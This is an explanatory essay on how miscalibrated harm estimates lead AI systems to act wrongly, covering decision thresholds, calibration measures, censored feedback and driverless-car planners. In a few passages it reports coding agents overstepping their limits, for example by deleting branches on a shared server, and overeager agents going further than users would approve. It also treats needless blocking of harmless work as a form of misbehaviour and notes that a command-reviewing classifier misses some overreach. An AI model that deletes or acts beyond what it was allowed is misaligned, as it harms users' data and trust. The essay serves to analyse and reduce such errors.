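# Miscalibrated harm predictions as a cause of AI misbehavior

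## Harm estimates, values and calibration

Many AI systems choose what to do partly by predicting how much damage each option would cause. A driverless car estimates the chance of a collision before it changes lane. A content-moderation system scores posts for abuse. A language-model agent, which is a language model that runs commands and edits files for a user, has to tell safe commands from destructive ones. The part of a system that makes these predictions is its harm model, and the number or label it gives for one action, text or situation is a harm estimate. A harm model is miscalibrated when its probabilities do not match how often harm follows.

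An agent asked to free some disk space might find a folder of old files, classify them as unused, and then have to choose between deleting them and asking the user first. Real agents have got this kind of choice wrong. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a case in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

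The decision about the folder depends on a prediction and a valuation. The prediction is how likely it is that somebody still needs the files, and whether losing them would mean an hour of rebuilding or the permanent loss of a year of records. The valuation is how much worse that loss would be than an interruption that turns out to be unnecessary. Access logs, backups and past incidents can inform the prediction, but they don't determine the valuation, and two people who accept the same prediction may reasonably disagree about it.

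Expected harm is the probability of a harm times its severity, so a 2% chance of losing 50 hours of work is an expected harm of one hour. When several bad outcomes are possible, the total is the sum of their expected harms. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* text, also defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it doesn't require multiplying them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades the severity of agent sessions from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) through 7 (deleting rows from a production database) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code). This scale ranks harms, but a 10 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 5. Calculating expected harm requires a unit such as hours or money, for which "twice as bad" has a meaning.

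### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that the deletion destroys something needed. Let C_fn be the cost of letting that harm through (a false negative) and C_fp the cost of a needless block (a false positive), and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Deleting without asking has an expected cost of p × C_fn, since it goes wrong only when the files mattered. Asking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, since it is a waste only when they did not. The agent should therefore ask whenever

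(1 − p) × C_fp ≤ p × C_fn,

and solving for p gives p ≥ t*, where

t* = C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

This t* is the decision threshold, the harm probability above which a system should block, brake, refuse or ask. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule for all two-way choices, including those where correct decisions also have costs. He pointed out that the costs always affect the decision through a single number. In the simple case, that number is the cost ratio, C_fn divided by C_fp, and it is where values enter the decision.

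Suppose a loss is 99 times as bad as a needless interruption. The agent should then ask before deleting if it estimates the probability of a loss to be above t* = 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. If its estimate is 2%, the expected harm is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 interruptions from deleting and 0.98 from asking, so it should ask. If its estimate is 0.5%, the figures are 0.495 and 0.995, so it should delete. A user who thinks the loss is only 19 times as bad as an interruption has a threshold of 5% and would want the files deleted in both cases.

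At the 2% level, the policy is still right even though 98 of every 100 interruptions are needless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives much lower figures. It states that some tasks are so dangerous that a model should decline them even if only one in 1,000 users, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Read as thresholds, these figures imply that wrongly helping is 999 or 999,999 times as bad as wrongly declining. Under the same passage, a model should carry out other tasks even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

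The formula assumes that asking saves the files, which depends on whether the person reads the question. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts, and only 13.6% of them refused it. If asking averts only 13.6% of losses, and losing the files is 99 times as bad as asking needlessly, the threshold rises from 1% to about 7%.

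### Calibration and discrimination

A system can compare p with t* only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 cases with an estimate of 2% end in harm. Formally, P(harm | estimate = s) = s for every value s. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

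Calibration is a property of many estimates taken together, and one bad outcome rarely shows that any of them was wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who judges from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis. The patient turns out to have psoriasis, but the doctor's judgment was correct given what the image showed. Similarly, an agent that deletes a file somebody needed may have been right to estimate a 0.5% chance of harm.

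Calibrated probabilities are useful because people who weigh false alarms and missed cases differently can each apply their own threshold to the same number, which they can't do with only a label. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, compare an eye scan that indicates a 0.1% chance of disease with one that indicates a 30% chance. A classifier would label neither patient "likely diseased", but a doctor would probably treat the two differently.

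Discrimination is how well a model ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, regardless of whether its probabilities are calibrated. If 69 of 1,000 proposed deletions would destroy something needed, a harm model that assigns each deletion a 6.9% probability of harm is perfectly calibrated. But it can't tell the deletions apart, so the system would block all 1,000 with a 1% threshold and allow all 1,000 with a 10% threshold.

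A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still produce inaccurate estimates. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives an example in which a high-risk patient receives an estimate of 7% and a low-risk patient 1%, while the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The ranking is correct, but both estimates are ten times too low. A doctor who treats anyone with an estimated risk above 5% would leave the low-risk patient untreated, even though that patient's observed risk is 10%. According to the medical-statistics article *Calibration*, systematic reviews have found that studies of prediction models assess discrimination, or how well a model ranks people by risk, far more often than calibration.

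To put a number on miscalibration, researchers sort predictions into bins and compare the average estimate in each bin with the observed frequency. Here is an invented harm model that has scored the same 1,000 deletions:

| Average estimate | Deletions | Harmful | Observed frequency | Gap (points) | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 24 | 3% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 150 | 15 | 10% | 10 | 1.5 |
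| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to the expected calibration error (ECE), 4.5 percentage points or 0.045. An early formula for it, in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), uses ten bins. Wide bins hide errors, while narrow ones hold too few cases to give a reliable frequency. The largest single gap, here 20 points, is the maximum calibration error. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends considering it in high-risk uses. That paper computes both measures from a model's confidence in its chosen answer, whereas the table uses the probability of harm, so ECE figures from different studies may not measure the same quantity.

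An average over bins can also misrepresent how much miscalibration affects decisions. Suppose the cost ratio is 99 to 1, which puts the threshold for blocking a deletion at 1%, and every estimate in the top row is below that. The system then deletes all 800 of those folders, although their real harm rate is three times the threshold. The estimates in the other two rows are much further off, but the system blocks those deletions, as it should even with perfect estimates. Miscalibration therefore leads to wrong decisions only in the row with the smallest gap. Hullman and colleagues note that, in general, ECE sets only a loose upper bound on what a decision-maker loses by trusting the predictions.

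The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0, so lower is better. If each estimate equals its bin's average, the model in the table scores 0.053 and the model that always gives 6.9% scores 0.064. The model in the table is therefore better on the Brier score but worse on ECE. Silva Filho and colleagues explain how the score splits into calibration loss and refinement loss, which is the penalty for giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently. Recalibration can remove only the calibration loss, which is 0.004 for the model in the table and zero for the constant one. Their refinement losses are 0.049 and 0.064, respectively.

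Even the Brier score is not enough to choose a model, because the choice also depends on how much worse a loss is than a needless interruption. If a loss counts 99 times as much, the constant model makes the system block everything, which causes 931 needless interruptions. With the model in the table, the system allows 24 losses and blocks 155 harmless deletions, for a total of 24 × 99 + 155 = 2,531. If a loss counts only 19 times as much, the model in the table does better, with a total of 611 against 931 for the constant model.

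### Ignorance and chance

An estimate can be uncertain because the outcome is inherently unpredictable or because the model lacks information. Whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb in the next second may stay partly unpredictable however good the car's model becomes. In the case of the files, someone either needs them or doesn't, but the agent hasn't found out which. More data could reduce this second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, so the agent could check the access log instead of deleting the files or asking about them.

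Silva Filho and colleagues divide the expected score in this way, into an epistemic loss, which arises because the model falls short of the best possible one, and an irreducible loss, which even the best model would incur with the same inputs. If the agent never receives the access log, the best it can do is estimate the harm rate among folders that look alike, and the remaining uncertainty counts as irreducible for that set of inputs. Its estimates may still be well calibrated, even though it is poorly informed.

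A classifier's ordinary scores don't reliably indicate when it is unable to classify an input. Rudner and Toner describe a program for reading zip codes that is given an image of a squashed bug and must still divide its scores among the ten digits. They also warn about distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it meets in use, such as when a self-driving car trained in San Francisco drives through snow in Boston. A model that is well calibrated in San Francisco may not be well calibrated in Boston.

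### What counts as harm

To calculate the observed frequencies in the table, somebody has to decide which deletions were harmful. Philosophers have two main accounts of harm. On the counterfactual account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a quantity that a system can estimate before acting. For each possible outcome, the system calculates how much better off the person would have been under some default action, counts this as zero if they would not have been better off, and averages over the outcomes.

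In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but the first harms no one, while half of the patients killed by the second would have survived untreated. A system therefore cannot tell from outcome statistics alone which treatment is more harmful.

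On the causal account, an action harms a person if it causes a bad outcome, even if something else would have caused the same outcome a moment later. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before a rebel force would have killed everyone in it. Most people would say that the drone harmed the refugees, although they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been. The paper defines an action as harmful if it causes an outcome that is worse for the person than an alternative and below a default level. The default can vary with custom, so a waiter who gets no tip falls below it in the United States but not in a country where nobody expects tips.

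The same problem arises with the folder if a nightly script was going to erase it anyway. Two people can agree on every fact and every probability and still disagree about whether the agent did harm, so choosing a definition of harm is not a question of prediction. The choice does affect measurements of calibration, because relabeling the cases under the other definition changes the observed frequencies, and a model that was calibrated under the first definition may no longer be.

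### The claim

Misbehavior here covers both errors in the threshold formula: taking or allowing harmful actions, and blocking harmless ones. Blocking harmless actions counts because, as Anthropic tells its models, an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. In Anthropic's first published tests of the classifier that reviews its coding agent's commands, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real commands and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Most of these errors are malfunctions under that scheme, though a system that helps a criminal because it underestimates the danger also belongs under misuse.

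The hypothesis is that wrong harm estimates cause more of this misbehavior than value disagreement does. Value disagreement means disagreeing about what counts as harm, or how to weigh harms, even when the predictions agree. To compare the two causes in a single incident, an evaluator can correct the harm estimate, keep the definition and weighting of harms fixed, and see whether the action changes. The evaluator can then keep the original estimate and change the definition or weighting instead. In some incidents either change will alter the action, because a wrong estimate and a different weighting can lead to the same action.

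In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They expect mistakes to be significantly less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of their plan. By "severe" they mean large enough to harm humanity significantly, so their judgement does not cover smaller harms such as deleted folders. They also use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a system that training has led to believe that some harmful action is good.

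Anthropic's list of reasons why an agent might do something dangerous includes honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. These mistakes fit well with the claim that miscalibrated harm predictions cause misbehavior. The list also includes overeager behavior, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. An overeager agent may have predicted the effects of its action correctly, so the number of cases attributed to miscalibration depends a good deal on how one classifies overeager behavior.

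## How a wrong harm estimate becomes a wrong action

The threshold rule from the previous section is easier to analyze in odds than in probabilities. The odds of harm are p / (1 − p), so a 3% probability is odds of 3 to 97. In logarithms, the rule is to block when

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≥ ln(C_fp / C_fn).

The left side is the prediction and the right side is the valuation. The right side equals −ln R, where R is the cost ratio C_fn / C_fp.

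Suppose the harm model's log-odds equal the true log-odds plus an error e. The system then blocks when

true log-odds + e ≥ −ln R, or true log-odds ≥ −ln(R × exp(e)).

A system with cost ratio R and error e therefore acts like one with perfect estimates and a cost ratio of R × exp(e). A negative error, which understates the danger, has the same effect on the action as giving the harm less weight.

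The file-deleting agent from the previous section has a cost ratio of 99 to 1, so it should ask before deleting files if the probability of a loss is above 1%. If the true probability is 3% but its harm model estimates 0.3%, the agent deletes the files when it should have asked. The estimated odds (0.0030) are the true odds (0.0309) divided by 10.3. An agent with correct estimates would also have deleted the files if its cost ratio had been 99 / 10.3, or about 9.6 to 1, so the deletion alone isn't enough to tell whether the estimate or the cost ratio was wrong.

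For any one decision, misjudging the odds of harm has the same effect as using a different cost ratio. If a model understates the odds tenfold for every action, a single lower cost ratio reproduces all of its behavior. But if it understates the risk of deletions and overstates the risk of installing software, no single cost ratio would produce the same pattern of actions.

Developers sometimes introduce such an error deliberately. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner with a component that predicts collisions. Collisions are rare in the training data, so the training procedure gives them 20 times the weight of other outcomes. With that weighting alone, a perfectly trained predictor would report odds 20 times too high, and a 1% risk would appear as about 17%. Under a threshold rule, this would have the same effect as multiplying the cost ratio by 20. The planner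 subtracts a penalty for predicted risk from each plan's score instead of applying such a threshold.

### Errors near a low threshold

The smaller the probability, the more an error of a given size changes the odds. Reporting 1% instead of 2% roughly halves the odds, so a cost ratio of 99 has the effect of a ratio of 49. Reporting 50% instead of 51% lowers the effective ratio only to 95, although expected calibration error counts both as one-point errors.

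An error changes the action only if the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold t*. The extra expected loss is then |p − t*| × (C_fp + C_fn), where p is the true probability. If a harmful deletion is 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, the threshold is 1%, and the worst errors are those that make a substantial risk look negligible. Wrongly deleting at a true risk of 3% adds an expected loss equal to 2 needless interruptions, and at a true risk of 30% it adds 29. Wrongly blocking a deletion never adds more than 1.

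High overall accuracy can hide these errors, because most actions are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful and a classifier misses 60 of them but gets everything else right, it is 99.4% accurate and lets most of the harmful actions through. The benchmark *Safety-Flag* (2026) found a similar problem in guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe. The guards raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose language models and were better calibrated, yet Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Operators usually run guards at a low false-alarm rate to avoid blocking ordinary users. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) therefore argues that the share of harmful items a guard catches at that rate matters more than its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms.

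### Four kinds of failure

People often call any bad harm estimate miscalibrated, so the word can refer to four different failures. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's estimates to match observed outcomes, fixes only some of them.

Sometimes the probabilities are too high or too low, as with the 3% risk reported as 0.3%. Recalibration can correct this if there are enough outcomes near the threshold. That may take a lot of data, since 1,000 deletions with a 1% risk each would produce about ten losses, give or take three.

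Other models rank cases badly, rating safe actions as more dangerous than harmful ones. Recalibration can't fix this because it normally keeps cases in the same order. Qu and colleagues point out that drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so a model trained on driving records can learn that braking predicts a collision. A planner using that model would avoid braking when braking was most needed. To correct this, they penalize the model during training whenever adding harder braking to a plan raises its predicted risk.

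Whether the ranking of actions or the size of the estimates matters more depends on how the system uses the estimates. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on agents that learn from recorded data, notes that reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly. But underestimating costs can make an agent unsafe, because its total cost must stay within a fixed budget.

A model can also get the severity wrong. An agent may correctly estimate a 2% chance that somebody needs a folder, but assume that a backup exists and that restoring the folder would take an hour. If there is no backup, the loss could be a hundred times larger. In the threshold rule, understating the severity tenfold has the same effect as caring a tenth as much about the loss. Recalibrating the probability would not fix this error. Developers can separately compare predicted losses with actual ones, although the worst losses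 may be too rare to appear in the records.

Finally, a model may have no category for a harm. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared filters that remove text from training data with guard models that check text. The filters missed harms involving privacy, intellectual property and political content. One guard model, Qwen3Guard, labeled some sentences unsafe that had passed every filter. Of these, 24.0% concerned non-violent illegal acts and 22.8% concerned politically sensitive topics, neither of which the filters covered. Recalibration can't correct an estimate that the model never makes. Raising a single overall score to allow for the missing harms would block more harmless text without identifying the harmful sentences. Whether politically sensitive text is harmful at all is also debatable, so a missing category may reflect a decision about values rather than a failure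 of prediction.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if a harm model has no systematic bias, its estimates can be too low for the actions a system ends up taking. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the best estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, because choosing this way favors options whose estimates are too optimistic.

Suppose an agent has ten ways to free disk space, each with a true expected harm of 5. Its estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates is, on average, 1.54 below the true value. If the agent chooses the option with the lowest estimate, it therefore predicts about 3.5 units of harm on average, but the expected harm is still 5.

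In this example, the options are equally harmful, so it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. But errors in its estimates can cause harm if it must also decide whether to act at all. Suppose it may act only when the estimated harm is below 4, and with perfect estimates it would reject all ten options. A single option would pass by mistake 16% of the time, but at least one of the ten would pass 82% of the time.

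The expected disappointment depends on the number of options and how much they differ. With three equal options it is 0.85 standard deviations, and with 30 it is about 2. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had first given 0.22. At three standard deviations apart it is only 0.07, because the best option nearly always has the highest estimate. For many similar options, *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the disappointment as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and N is the number of options. One planner in that paper evaluates 9,000 candidates before acting, which would make its choice look about four standard deviations too good if the errors were independent.

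Real models also make larger errors on unfamiliar actions, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a model correctly estimates that one option does 5 units of harm, while its estimate for a less familiar option, which really does 7, has a standard deviation of 3. In about a quarter of such choices, the system picks the unfamiliar option because its estimated harm is lower, averaging 3.2. Qu and colleagues describe the same tendency in driving, where a planner tends to choose maneuvers that competent drivers rarely make, such as braking later. They also prove that the loss from choosing the wrong option is at most the sum of the errors on the chosen option and the best one, so accurate estimates for the other options give no protection.

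Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge about the options. If true harms are typically around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same spread, an estimate of 3.5 should become 4.25. If the options are independent and the prior is correct, the option with the lowest adjusted estimate will, on average, cause no more harm than estimated. The adjusted estimates are calibrated for the options being compared, unlike the raw ones.

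A model that is well calibrated on past cases may not be well calibrated on the options a search finds. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment above the level random assignment achieves. A standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose assignments and to evaluate them, still estimated gains of around 60%. They also show that false gains can arise even when the models are accurate, stable and well calibrated on historical data, and when choosing and evaluating use separate data. Small biases in the historical data can become large for the assignments the new policy selects.

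### Measurements in learned systems

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about harm estimates. Gao and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and error to earn rewards while keeping a safety cost below a limit. When an agent exceeds the limit, training pushes it toward actions with a lower estimated cost, which favors actions whose cost the model underestimates. Each estimate also builds on the estimate for the next state, so the errors accumulate. When Gao and colleagues compared the estimates from two standard training methods with average costs over 1,000 episodes, the estimates were consistently and significantly too low across several environments.

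Other experiments measure progress toward a goal instead of harm, but the selection works the same way. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner in a simulated maze. The planner uses a world model to predict the state an action would lead to, and searches for actions it predicts will end near the goal. From each of 300 starting states, the researchers executed both recorded action sequences and sequences found by long searches. On average, the model underestimated the final distance from the goal by 1.9 units for the recorded sequences and by 17.4 for the searched ones. Its ranking of the searched sequences was no better than chance.

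Jia and colleagues separated prediction from valuation in simulated robot-arm tasks. They scored plans by how far the outcome was from the goal, then measured how well the scores separated successes from failures using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores better than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). Scores based on real outcomes reached 0.94, but scores based on the model's predictions of those outcomes reached only 0.54. The objective was sound, so these failures support the view that wrong predictions can cause wrong actions without any disagreement over values. In two other environments, most failures occurred because the search never tried a plan that worked, although the model would have ranked it above the chosen one.

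*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) describes simulated robots that searched for plans that a model of human preferences rated highly. Harder search reduced the true return by up to 76%, although the preference model agreed with 75–97% of the labels held back for testing. In a drawer-opening task with human labels, the robot opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the imitation policy from which the search started opened it in all 10 of its runs. This case is harder to classify, because the model's errors were about what people wanted.

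Stronger search doesn't always make the problem worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all the planners it compared overestimated their returns by similar amounts (2.05 to 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon). Much of this shared error arose because the model's value estimates were optimistic by design. There was no evidence that the strongest optimizer exploited the model more than simple sampling did.

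### Censored feedback

People can usually find out whether harm followed an action that a system carried out, but they don't find out what would have happened if the system had not blocked an action. This missing evidence, called censored feedback, allows false alarms to persist.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder only if it estimates the chance of harm to be below 1%. It handles two kinds of folder, and deleting either kind has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, but it estimates 0.2% for the first kind and 5% for the second. After deleting 1,000 folders of the first kind, the agent can see from about five losses that its estimate was too low. It never deletes the second kind, so it never gets the evidence to correct the 5% estimate. Asking the user is more informative than refusing to delete, because the agent can observe the outcome if the user approves.

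Helmbold and colleagues studied this kind of one-sided feedback in 2000 under the name "apple tasting". *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives spam filtering as a common example, because users report spam that reaches the inbox but may never see a legitimate message in the junk folder. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that in some problems, a learner that sees every answer makes a limited number of mistakes however long it runs. With one-sided feedback, even the best learner's mistakes in these problems grow with the square root of the number of cases, so 100 times as many cases lead to about ten times as many mistakes.

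Lakkaraju and colleagues described the same problem in human decisions in 2017 and called it "selective labels". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes their main example, bail decisions. A court can see whether a defendant it released commits another crime, but not whether a defendant it detained would have.

Retraining doesn't necessarily correct a wrong estimate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay, but the lender's model accepts only one group, 10% of the applicants. Everyone in that group repays, so retraining on the accepted loans strengthens the rule that rejects the other 90%. Retraining on data from all applicants would have removed the rule.

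The lender may not see the error in its own performance figures either. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender whose initial training data contained no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of the population. The model rejected everyone in that group in every later round. Its AUROC was 0.811 on the data it had collected but 0.660 on the whole population. A model that started with representative data scored 0.795 on its collected data and 0.756 on the whole population, so the worse model looked slightly better in the lender's records.

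Incident reports are a biased guide to how systems misbehave because a harmful deletion is much more likely to appear in them than a needless refusal. Appeals provide some information about needless blocks. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows that the number of moderation decisions reversed on appeal is a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals, provided that each reversal concerns a different decision and applies the original evidence and standard. This count omits wrongful removals that nobody appeals.

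In some systems, the errors that stay hidden are misses. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system that sorts content for human review, where reviewers label most of the items the system escalates but few of those it passes automatically. The operators audit a random sample of passed items and weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection, so if they check one item in 50, each miss they find counts as 50. Applying the same method to blocked actions would mean letting some of them go ahead, which may be unacceptable when the possible harm is serious.

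Selective labels can also damage a model's ranking, which recalibration can't repair. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs) which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Among patients whom doctors had sent for invasive testing, the models had an AUROC of 0.740–0.770. For untested patients, the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days as a stand-in for missed disease, and the AUROC was 0.381–0.478, worse than chance. Doctors tend to test patients with normal-looking ECGs only when something else is alarming, so among tested patients a normal ECG can be a sign of disease. The different outcome measure probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because models trained on types of heart attack that are visible on an ECG still reached 0.680–0.709.

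The data may also record only what an earlier system decided. In a simulated fraud investigation in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to identify dishonest couriers. It treated couriers as thieves if the company had deactivated them or confirmed a theft case against them, and built a model that predicted those labels with an AUROC of 0.932. It then acted against only one courier, who was not among the 78 targets. The prompt had recommended using those labels, so the choice was not entirely the agent's own.

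## Driverless cars: collision risk and three investigated failures

Driverless cars calculate expected harm more explicitly than most AI systems do. When one hurts somebody, investigators can often reconstruct from its logs what the software predicted at each moment. They can then check whether the car acted on a wrong estimate, and whether weighing the harms differently would have prevented the crash.

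### From detection to a chosen path

A planner, the software that decides where the car goes next, depends on several earlier estimates. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detect an object. Software classifies it, for example as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian, and predicts where it will move over the next few seconds. For each path the car could take, the planner calculates the probability of a collision and multiplies it by an estimate of the injury. It chooses a path based partly on these risks.

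*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) gives the full calculation for a driverless car's path planner. At every time step, the planner generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user. It rules out paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless nothing better is available, scores the rest, and follows the path with the best score until the next time step. A neural network predicts each road user's future position as a bell curve around the most likely path. The planner uses that curve and the shapes of the vehicles to calculate the probability of a collision.

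The injury estimate starts from the change in speed that a collision would cause. If road user B hits road user A, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. A 1,500 kg car that hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) changes the pedestrian's speed by 13.2 m/s and its own by only 0.7 m/s. A logistic function then converts this change into a harm value between 0 and 1:

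H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

H is based on the probability of an injury that is serious or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on where the impact occurs.

Suppose that c₀ is 5, c₁ is 0.3 per m/s and c_area is zero (invented values). The pedestrian's harm value is then 0.26, or 0.05 if the car is going half as fast. If the chance of collision is 2% in both cases, halving the speed cuts the risk from 0.0052 to 0.0009. If the predicted Δv is 5 m/s too low, the odds of a serious injury look about 4.5 times lower than they are.

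A path has a collision probability at every moment. Because these probabilities are not independent, the planner uses the highest value of probability times harm along the path as its estimate of the path's risk. If the harm value is constant, this estimate can't exceed the risk of the whole path, but it may be too low. For example, a cyclist who faces a 1% chance of being hit at each of several moments may face more than a 1% chance overall.

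Multiplying one probability by one injury value also ignores uncertainty about how bad the collision would be. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, instead average severity over everything the car is unsure of:

R = ∫ s(θ, v_e, v_o) p(z) dz.

Here z contains the other vehicle's position, heading θ and speed v_o, and p(z) is how likely each combination of these is. The car's own speed is v_e, and s is the severity of the collision. The integral covers every combination in which the two vehicles overlap. Suppose a collision is certain and its severity is proportional to the square of the impact speed, which is equally likely to be 5 or 15 m/s. The average severity is then proportional to (25 + 225) / 2 = 125, whereas using the average speed of 10 m/s would give only 100.

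Severity also depends on which parts of the vehicles collide. The method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles and gives each pair of circles its own severity function, so a front-to-side collision can count as worse than a front-to-rear one. The circles extend slightly beyond the real vehicles, so the method overestimates the probability of a collision. It is fast enough for real-time planning, but it assumes that position, heading and speed are independent and that the car knows its own motion exactly.

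These calculations depend on accurate path predictions. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a driving agent by trial and error to limit risk, measured by collision probability and harm. A neural network predicted the paths of other vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists, the researchers added random noise to their recorded paths. The results therefore don't show how the agent would behave if it badly mispredicted where a pedestrian was going. To save time, the software calculates a collision probability only if the most likely paths overlap. If it wrongly predicts that someone will stay in the next lane, it may never calculate the risk of hitting them.

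### Where values enter

Geisslinger and colleagues apply most of their ethical choices after estimating the risks. They combine four principles in one cost:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

J_B is the average risk to all road users, and J_E measures how unequally the risk is spread among them. J_M depends on the greatest possible harm, however unlikely. J_R reduces the weight given to people responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule, though never to zero. The weights w_B, w_E and w_M determine how much each principle counts. The planner normally also penalizes discomfort and delay, but if no path meets its requirements, it scores paths on risk alone.

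Suppose path A poses a risk of 0.04 to a cyclist and none to the car's passenger, while path B poses 0.025 to each. Path A has the lower average risk (0.02 against 0.025), but path B distributes risk equally. Suppose also that the planner scores each path by adding half the difference between the two risks to their average, ignores its other principles, and chooses the lower score. Path A scores 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04 and path B scores 0.025, so the planner chooses B. If it underestimates the cyclist's risk on path A by half, path A scores 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02, and the planner chooses A. It would also have chosen A with the correct estimates if the weight on the difference had been less than an eighth instead of a half. As with the decision threshold in the previous section, an observer can't tell from the action alone whether the estimate or the weight was responsible.

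Choosing the maximum acceptable risk is also a value judgment. The maximum can't be zero, because a car allowed no risk would never move. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the safety of human drivers as a first guide, but expect the public to demand that driverless cars be considerably safer.

Some value judgments affect the injury estimate itself. The harm function leaves out age, gender and property damage, and it doesn't rank death above a lifelong disability. Geisslinger and colleagues also made the function symmetrical between the two sides of the car, so that a bias in the crash records would not put front-seat passengers at a disadvantage. A developer who wanted only the closest fit to the records might not have done this.

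Another choice is whose risk to count. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out that the same maneuver can pose a different risk to each person involved. A collision between a car and a truck is usually worse for the people in the car, and a driver can't anticipate a vehicle in their blind spot. They criticize Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating risk only from the driverless car's point of view.

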